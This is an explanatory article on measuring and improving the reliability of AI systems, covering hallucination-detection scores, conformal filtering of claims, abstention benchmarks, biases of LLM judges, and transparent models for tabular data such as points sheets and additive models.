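In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.69 for measuring entropy without grouping answers by meaning. An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, the method rates the right one as more doubtful about a fifth of the time.

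*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims in a longer text. The model writes 25 more versions, and the score depends on how many support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A claim that all 25 versions contradict also scores 0, even though they agree that it is wrong, so users of the adapted score also need to check which group is largest.

### Cheaper estimates and internal activity

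Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Other methods need only the original answer. They use the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next word, which is high when the model assigns similar probabilities to many words.

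Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average of these entropies over an answer with the highest one. They include the highest because, in a long answer, the model may be uncertain only about the one word that states the fact. They compare both values with a reference distribution so that scores are comparable across models. In tests on ten models and eight sets of questions, the method did better than the other methods that need only one answer and the model's word probabilities. Its results were not statistically significantly different from those of methods that take several samples, but this does not show that they are equally good.

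If a commercial model doesn't supply its probabilities, a developer can run its answer through a separate open model and measure the entropy there. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's if the two models contain different knowledge.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where semantic entropy fails. A model computes a raw score for each possible next word, then converts the scores to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2 and −3. Ma and colleagues use the raw scores because they think the size of the scores carries information about the model's knowledge, and they report better detection of wrong answers on several benchmarks. The method might catch an answer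 that the model repeats without much basis. It is less likely to catch a false claim that the model learned from thousands of web pages, since its raw scores would probably be high too.

Researchers can also train a detector on the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another. The detector, called a probe, is often a weighted sum of those numbers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains one to predict semantic entropy, so the method needs samples only during training, and nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. On the small model Llama-2-7B, these probes beat probes trained directly on correctness, but not sampling methods that use ten times as much computation. They presumably also miss repeated errors, since they are trained to predict semantic entropy.

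Larger models have given better results. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Oscar Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as real or invented, then trained probes on the labels. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

A probe is useful in practice only if it works on subjects its training didn't cover, and the evidence that probes can do this is mixed. The probes trained on semantic entropy carried over to new tasks better than those trained on correctness. Obeso and colleagues' probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on names, dates and citations. But Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that detectors trained on one dataset often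 failed on others, which suggests that models have no single internal signal for truth. All of these tests used open models, because outsiders can't read the internal activity of models such as Claude or GPT-6.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A confidence score doesn't tell a developer where to draw the line. Conformal filtering, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied to language models in 2024, chooses the line so that the filtered answers meet a target:

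1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, generate an answer to each, and split the answers into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, and label it right or wrong.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only right claims.
4. Sort these thresholds from smallest to largest. With n answers and an error allowance of α, pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
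5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below that threshold.

Suppose an answer has a right claim scoring 0.9, a wrong one scoring 0.6 and a right one scoring 0.4. To remove the wrong claim, the answer's threshold must be just above 0.6, which also removes the right claim at 0.4. With 99 such answers and an allowance of 10%, the developer picks the 90th smallest threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the full rule.

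The method works because a new answer also has its own, unknown threshold. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any position when all 100 thresholds are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the one the developer picked. In that case, every claim left in the new answer is right. The method therefore guarantees that at least 90% of answers have only correct claims left, which is stricter than guaranteeing that 90% of claims are right.

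The guarantee depends on correct labels and on new questions that resemble the old ones. It is also an average over all questions, so a system could meet a 90% target with 97% on history and 70% on medicine. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) offers a separate guarantee for each group of questions, but each group then needs its own labelled examples.

Filtering claims one at a time can also leave a conclusion without its reason. For example, the filter might delete "26 pounds is 11.8 kilograms" but keep "so the dose is 177 milligrams". One remedy is to record which claims follow from which and filter them together. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this assumes someone knows the true dependencies, which isn't always the case.

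The price of the guarantee is deleted text. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the filter on systems that search up to three times, using what they found in one search to write the next query. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and 60 questions from each of three public sets. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers contained only supported claims. With a 95% target, the figure rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter deleted most of what the models had written. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

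| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left | Share of those answers that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31% | 48% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 28% | 52% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 5% | 11% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% |

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, filtering to meet the 95% target removed everything from nine answers out of ten. Only 72% of the remaining answers were fully supported, about the same rate as some of the unfiltered systems. A user who assumed that one of these answers was 95% reliable would trust it far too much.

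The scores are part of the problem. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by how closely it resembled a retrieved document that also resembled the question. A claim that the dose is 390 milligrams resembles a dosage page about as closely as a claim that it is 177 milligrams. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also concludes that the filter's usefulness depends critically on the scoring method.

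The small number of questions probably made the losses worse. Rehman and Yeh used half of each set to choose the threshold. With 30 answers and a 5% allowance, the method uses the 30th-ranked threshold (31 × 0.95, rounded up), which is the highest. A single answer with a high-scoring error therefore determined how much text the filter deleted. The same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims, so "supported" here means that the model judged its own claims to be supported.

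### Short factual questions

A test of whether models decline to answer when they should has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does this with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It gave the models no search tools and told them to answer only if they were confident. Another model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

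Of the 36 models in the first round, only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, at 39%, but when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, instead of a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it isn't comparable with OpenAI's rates, which are per claim. GPT-5 guessed this often despite being told to answer only if confident, so such instructions may achieve little unless a model has been trained to decline.

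Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version without the questions that had become too easy, lists a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026. The lowest hallucination rates belong to two Gemini 4 models, at about 4%. For one of them, the unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The other shares follow from the published figures:

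| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, original questions) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | at most 53% | 4.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score because it answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines. The earlier Claude Fable 5 also led on both net score and accuracy, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, with about the same net score.

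The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, ranks third on that list at 8%, but it probably declines most of the questions.

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% confidence target in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. That target is far too low for some uses, such as legal filings. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, and that one court had imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on the lawyers responsible. With a 90% target, a model would lose nine points for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 would then score about −29 (79 − 9 × 12), and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least about 24 (45 − 9 × 2.3). The ranking might change again if the instructions stated the penalty, since both models could then decline to answer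 more often.

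## Grading quality and giving reasons for the grade

An answer can be accurate and still be poor. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the parent that the limit is 177 milligrams, but only after three paragraphs on the history of the drug, and without converting the dose to millilitres of the parent's syrup. Most of the answer is irrelevant, and it is incomplete because the parent still can't measure the dose. Quality also covers clarity, style and fitness for purpose, which depends on the reader, since a pharmacist might want a formula that would confuse a parent.

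If a grader gives an answer only a score, such as 3 out of 5, developers can compare systems but can't tell what to fix, and nobody can check the grade. When the grader also marks the faulty passages and explains what is wrong with each one, developers can see what to fix and others can check whether they agree. Translators have graded work this way for decades.

### Marking errors in translations

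Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a grading system that came out of a European research project in the early 2010s. A reviewer compares a translation with the original, marks each error, and gives it a category and a severity. A major error could mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does little harm. In a common version, major errors cost 5 points and minor ones 1 point. Here is how a reviewer might mark a 200-word translation of a paracetamol leaflet:

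| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 milligrams per pound" instead of "per kilogram" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| The sentence about waiting between doses is missing | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "Shake well the bottle" | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| "Syrup" in one place, "suspension" in another | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| "2,5 ml" with a decimal comma | Local conventions | Minor | 1 |
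| Total | | | 13 |

Dividing by the length gives 13 / 200 × 100 = 6.5 points per 100 words. A translation of the same length with 13 misplaced commas would also score 6.5, though it would be much safer to use. Some versions of MQM also have a critical level, which adds 25 points. If the reviewer rated the wrong unit as critical, the total would be 33 points, or 16.5 per 100 words.

In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators grade machine translations with MQM. Their ranking of the systems was very different from the one from crowd workers, who gave each translation a single score, and it put human translations clearly ahead of machine translations. The two groups of graders also differed in expertise, so the grading method may explain only part of the change.

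Marking errors by hand is slow, and in 2023 two research teams published programs that automate it. xCOMET, by Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues, gives a translation an overall score, highlights its errors and labels their severity, but doesn't explain them. InstructScore, by Wenda Xu and colleagues, is a language model trained on examples from GPT-4. It lists each error's location, type and severity, explains the error, and calculates the score by deducting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

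Google entered a later system, GemSpanEval, in a 2025 competition for translation metrics. It lists each error with its category and severity, and quotes the surrounding words so that users can tell which of two identical phrases is wrong. Its developers described it as competitive with xCOMET at finding errors, so its main advantage is the extra detail.

### Grading answers against written criteria

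A reviewer can spot a missing sentence in a translation by comparing it with the original. Most answers to questions have no original to compare with, so the grader needs criteria instead. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually by following such criteria. The criteria may be general, such as correctness and completeness, or specific to one question. For the medical test HealthBench (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write question-specific criteria.

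A model can also derive the criteria from a reference answer. In *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues describe a method that splits the reference answer into points and gives each a weight of 3, 2 or 1 for importance. The judge then marks each point as covered (1), partly covered (0.5) or missing (0), with a short explanation. This is how it might grade an answer to the parent:

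| Point in the reference answer | Weight | Coverage | Weight × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single dose is at most 177 milligrams | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait at least four hours between doses | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Give at most four doses a day | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Americans call the drug acetaminophen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | | 5 |

The score is 5/9, or 0.56. With equal weights it would be 2.5/4, or 0.63, because the drug's American name would count as much as the waiting time. Contradictions incur a separate penalty. If the answer had given 390 milligrams, its coverage would fall to 2/9 and the penalty would be 3/9.

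Yu and colleagues had ten models answer questions from ten datasets and checked whether the grading method's scores ranked the answers correctly. For questions about financial documents, they used GPT-4o's ranking as the reference. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with it, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 for a checklist written from the question alone. GPT-4o also ran the grading method, so the result may partly reflect the model's agreement with itself.

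A judge and a human expert will sometimes agree by chance. If each passes 80% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the two agree on 84% of answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether selected passages justified predictions about human rights cases. When given examples of one expert's comments, most models reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 with that expert, a level of agreement researchers usually call "fair". This figure was unreliable because the test used only 30 documents.

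An LLM judge's explanations can help people find out why its ratings differ from theirs. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared how a judge and human raters scored interpretations of what people had said. The judge marked down inferences that the human raters considered sound, and its explanation was often that something was "not explicitly stated". It also gave top marks to interpretations that repeated the original's subject matter but added little meaning.

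### Judging point by point or as a whole

Splitting an answer into points seems more careful than grading it whole, but it can make the verdict worse. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), Zhang gave judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade. They had to decide whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of questions:

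| What the judge splits into points | Questions with several answers (ASQA) | Questions answered by a list (QAMPARI) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Tokens used per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 570 |
| Nothing (it grades the whole answer) | 85.0% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 493 |
| The reference | 97.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 631 |
| Both | 90.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 852 |

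Splitting the answer, as a claim check does, can miss what the answer leaves out. When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete. Splitting the reference produces a list of what the answer should contain. For misconceptions, where the answer states something false rather than omitting something, the choice of which text to split made little difference.

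The test favoured splitting the reference because the complete answers were exact copies of it and the incomplete ones covered half of it. A judge that ticked off the reference's points was therefore checking almost exactly what the labels measured. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that the test counted as incomplete. One of them correctly gave the date the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified, but the reference also covered its passage. By Zhang's labels the order reversed, and Opus 4.6 got 54 right when it split the answer, 52 when it graded the whole and 50 when it split the reference. These differences are small, but they show that a developer has to decide whether an omission counts as a fault before choosing a method.

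### Position, length and a model's own style

LLM judges can also respond to things unrelated to quality. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured several of these biases in 2023. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also lengthened answers by repeating points in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 rated its own answers about 10 percentage points more favourably than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points, but the data were too limited to establish that the models favoured themselves.

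Zhang found much smaller effects in 2026. Reversing the order of the two answers changed at most 4% of verdicts, and adding a sentence of padding changed at most 10%. But these tests were easy, because one answer in each pair was deliberately false or incomplete, and the wording of the added sentence made clear that it was filler.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. To correct for length bias, Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. Before the correction, a model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed. The correction narrowed that range to between 42% and 52%. Developers can limit the effect of a model's preference for its own style by using judges from other companies,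 though models trained on similar text may share some preferences.

### Judging work that has no right answer

Correcting these biases doesn't help if the judge can't recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

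Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about whether a technique would work. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of those preferences. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

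The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and every other model was within the range that guessing could produce. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance in the same study. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two later models near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

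Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, far more than the small effect in Zhang's easier comparisons. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders, but the models with larger shifts still tended to be less accurate. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

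A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection has some support, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. The labels also record what ten people preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which research would have been more valuable.

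### Whether the stated reason caused the grade

An LLM judge might write that an answer lost marks for being unclear when it really lost them for being short. The order in which the judge writes is one clue to whether its stated reasons affected the verdict. Zhang asked for the verdict first and then the list of points. A language model writes from left to right, so the list couldn't have influenced the verdict unless the model had already worked through the points.

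*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a test for judges that rank summaries and explain the ranking. Researchers change a cue that isn't evidence of quality, such as a label, without changing the summaries. If the ranking or the explanation changes, the cue affected it. For example, if a judge prefers whichever summary is labelled "expert" and praises its clarity each time, the explanation is unfaithful because the label decided the ranking. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a judge could ignore every label and still give a false reason.

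Researchers can also test a stated reason by removing what it refers to. In 18 pairs in the TASTE study, both proposals answered the same question, and the models' written justifications suggested that this original question had driven 42% of their verdicts. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The question therefore did affect the verdicts, as the justifications had suggested, although 17 points is only about three pairs. A developer could test an ordinary grade similarly, by correcting the fault the judge named and seeing whether the score goes up.

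### Checking images with questions

A program can check whether a generated image matches its prompt by turning the prompt into questions. In TIFA, a method that Yushi Hu and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes the questions and expected answers, and a second model answers the questions from the image. For "a red cube on a blue sphere", the questions might be whether there is a cube, whether it is red, whether there is a sphere, whether it is blue, and whether the cube is on top. If the sphere is green but the rest is right, the image scores 4/5, and the failed question shows that the sphere's color is wrong.

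If the image has no sphere, asking about the sphere's colour makes no sense. Jaemin Cho and colleagues' Davidsonian Scene Graph (2023) records which questions depend on others and skips any that don't apply. Both methods check only what the prompt mentions, so a hand with six fingers could pass unless someone adds a question about it. The model that answers the questions can also be wrong, and an automatic check can become less accurate as image generators change. In late 2025, Amita Kamath and colleagues found that scores from GenEval, a popular test that relies on an object detector, differed from human judgments by up to 17.7 percentage points for newer image generators.

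## Building a readable model for data in tables

The checks described so far leave the system itself a black box. A developer can instead build a transparent model, which is easiest when the data form a table with meaningful columns. A bank, for example, may have one row for each past borrower, with columns for income, debts, missed payments and whether the person repaid the loan. To predict whether a new applicant will default, it can build a transparent model in five steps:

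1. Choose a form, such as a points sheet. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple one and measuring how much accuracy each more complex form adds.
2. Fit it. A program finds the points, rules or curves that best match the past cases.
3. Inspect it. People who know the subject read each part and look for patterns that make no sense.
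4. Correct it, by changing the faulty part or by repairing the data and fitting again.
5. Compare it with a black-box model on held-out data, meaning rows that the developer set aside before fitting. If the black-box model does much better, the transparent one is probably missing a real pattern.

### Points, rules and trees

A point-scoring system adds up whole numbers. Suppose the bank's sheet gives 2 points for a missed payment in the past year, 2 for debts above half of yearly income, and 1 for less than a year in the current job. A formula converts the total s into a risk of default:

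risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 3)))

An applicant whose only problem is a missed payment has 2 points and a risk of 1 / (1 + e) = 27%. If the applicant also has high debts, the total is 4 points and the risk is 1 / (1 + 1/e) = 73%. An applicant refused at 4 points can see that lower debts would have reduced the risk to 27%. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that this kind of information might satisfy the duty to explain.

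Doctors have written hundreds of such sheets by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a program called RiskSLIM that finds the points from data. It considers only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and looks for the sheet with the lowest value of

average error on past cases + λ × number of lines on the sheet

where λ is a penalty for each extra line. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is simpler but tends to be less accurate. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a sheet by hand before turning to RiskSLIM, which can solve problems with a moderate number of features in minutes.

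A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. A program called CORELS produced this list for predicting whether someone released from jail will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
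- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS also penalizes longer lists. If the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, its list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts that requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of these, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, which may be unfair, but anyone can see this rule and object to it.

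A decision tree is similar, except that each answer determines the next question. CART, a method from 1984, picks the best question at each point without reconsidering earlier ones. Rudin writes that methods of this kind might use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. Newer programs search for the best tree as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, GOSDT, on 79 tables. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than those from the ordinary method and slightly less accurate. The paper also found that programs designed to keep models small take much longer to train.

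### Additive models

A points sheet treats everyone above a cut-off alike. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve, so the risk can rise slowly up to one age and quickly after it. The formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of a yes. As in ContextCite, the function g converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. β₀ is the baseline, and each f is a curve that people can look at as a graph. Suppose a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia makes these contributions for one patient:

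| Part of the model | Contribution to log-odds | Running total | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Blood pressure | +1.5 | +0.3 | 57% |
| Temperature | −0.3 | 0.0 | 50% |

The log-odds add up to 0, so the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e⁰), or 50%. The patient's blood pressure raised the predicted risk the most. The model computed its answer by adding these four numbers, so this explanation isn't an estimate made afterwards.

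Single curves can't show that the effect of one feature depends on another. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used a form that adds terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface that people can read as a heat map. In the model of pneumonia deaths, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The program fits the single curves first and then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they could explain. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs, and the model uses 10 of them.

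Including pairs of inputs can make a large difference. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared models that predict how many bicycles people will hire. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used program that builds its curves from many small trees, had a typical error of about 100 bicycles with single curves and 49 with pairs. The two black-box models in the comparison had errors of 41 and 56. Pairs probably help here because the busy hours on working days differ from those at weekends, which separate curves for hour and day can't show.

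### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of data they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features. (Here AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk.)

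The team had also trained a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually put these patients straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors who used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, where their risk would have been much higher.

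The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, for example, a network might have rated pregnancy as safe. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

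Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients. Its AUROC on held-out patients was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model achieved most of that gain.

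The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues proposed either deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The program makes every term average zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, and suspected the same cause. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk, Caruana says the 1990s team missed the chest pain pattern because their rule-based system had learned no rule about it.

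Held-out data can't show whether such a repair is right. The asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care, so a model that correctly rates asthma as dangerous may score slightly worse on them. The size of the corrected risk has to come from medical knowledge. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*) notes that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive.

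Deleting a term may not remove its effect, because other features can carry the same information. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, fitted an EBM to a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. It detected 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Removing every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to 4, and adjusting the baseline for each sex as well reduced it to 1. Setting a different threshold for each sex, which can also be done with a black-box model, worked about as well. The EBM's transparency let the researchers see how sex entered the predictions, through pairs with age, general health and smoking, but it didn't produce a fairer result than separate thresholds did.

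### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations shouldn't use black-box models for high-stakes decisions when a transparent one would do as well. On tables with meaningful features, Rudin says, black-box models often have no significant advantage in accuracy, which is the usual argument for them, and being able to read a model can raise accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

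Rudin argues that after-the-fact explanations don't solve the problem, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. Black-box models are also hard to combine with outside information. For example, COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the scores leave it out.

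COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand it if it were published. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to charge for three simple rules. Rudin therefore proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

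The milder rule seems easier to enforce, since a regulator can check a reported comparison but can't easily prove that no good transparent model exists. However, organisations would have to try building a transparent model, and Rudin concedes that this can take more computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no one trained to do it. An organisation that wanted to keep its black-box model could also make a weak attempt at a transparent one and report the poor result, though critics could then try to do better.

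### Many equally accurate models

According to Rudin, accurate transparent models often exist because many different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) traces the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well, to noise. Suppose many borrowers default after an illness or a divorce, which the bank's table doesn't record. No model can predict those defaults, and a complicated one that tries to fit them will do worse on new applicants. So the developer has to use simpler models, many of which do about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes some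 that are simple enough to read.

This argument suggests that good transparent models are likely to exist but doesn't guarantee it, and finding them can take a lot of computation. Programs can now list every accurate small decision tree for some datasets, and *VAR* (2025) describes tools for browsing these sets. A bank could use such a tool to pick the tree that its loan officers find most sensible.

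*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that equally accurate models can differ in fairness, privacy and the causes they imply. The choice between them affects people, since an applicant refused by one points sheet might pass another that is just as accurate. A faithful explanation of the first sheet would show the applicant which points counted, but not why the bank chose that sheet.

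### Where the argument is weaker

Images and text need other methods. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model that uses only a few of them isn't easier to understand. Rudin agrees, and thinks noise matters less in images because a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. Complicated models can therefore perform much better than simple ones. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks. Researchers have instead tried to build recognisable concepts into neural networks.

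Transparent models can also be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They listed only the six terms that raised the risk most for a given patient. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays, and the next two were large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. A doctor can follow that list, but nobody has read the other 4,000 terms, so a mistake like the one about asthma could go unnoticed. This model is transparent only in Lipton's second sense, that a person can state what each part means.

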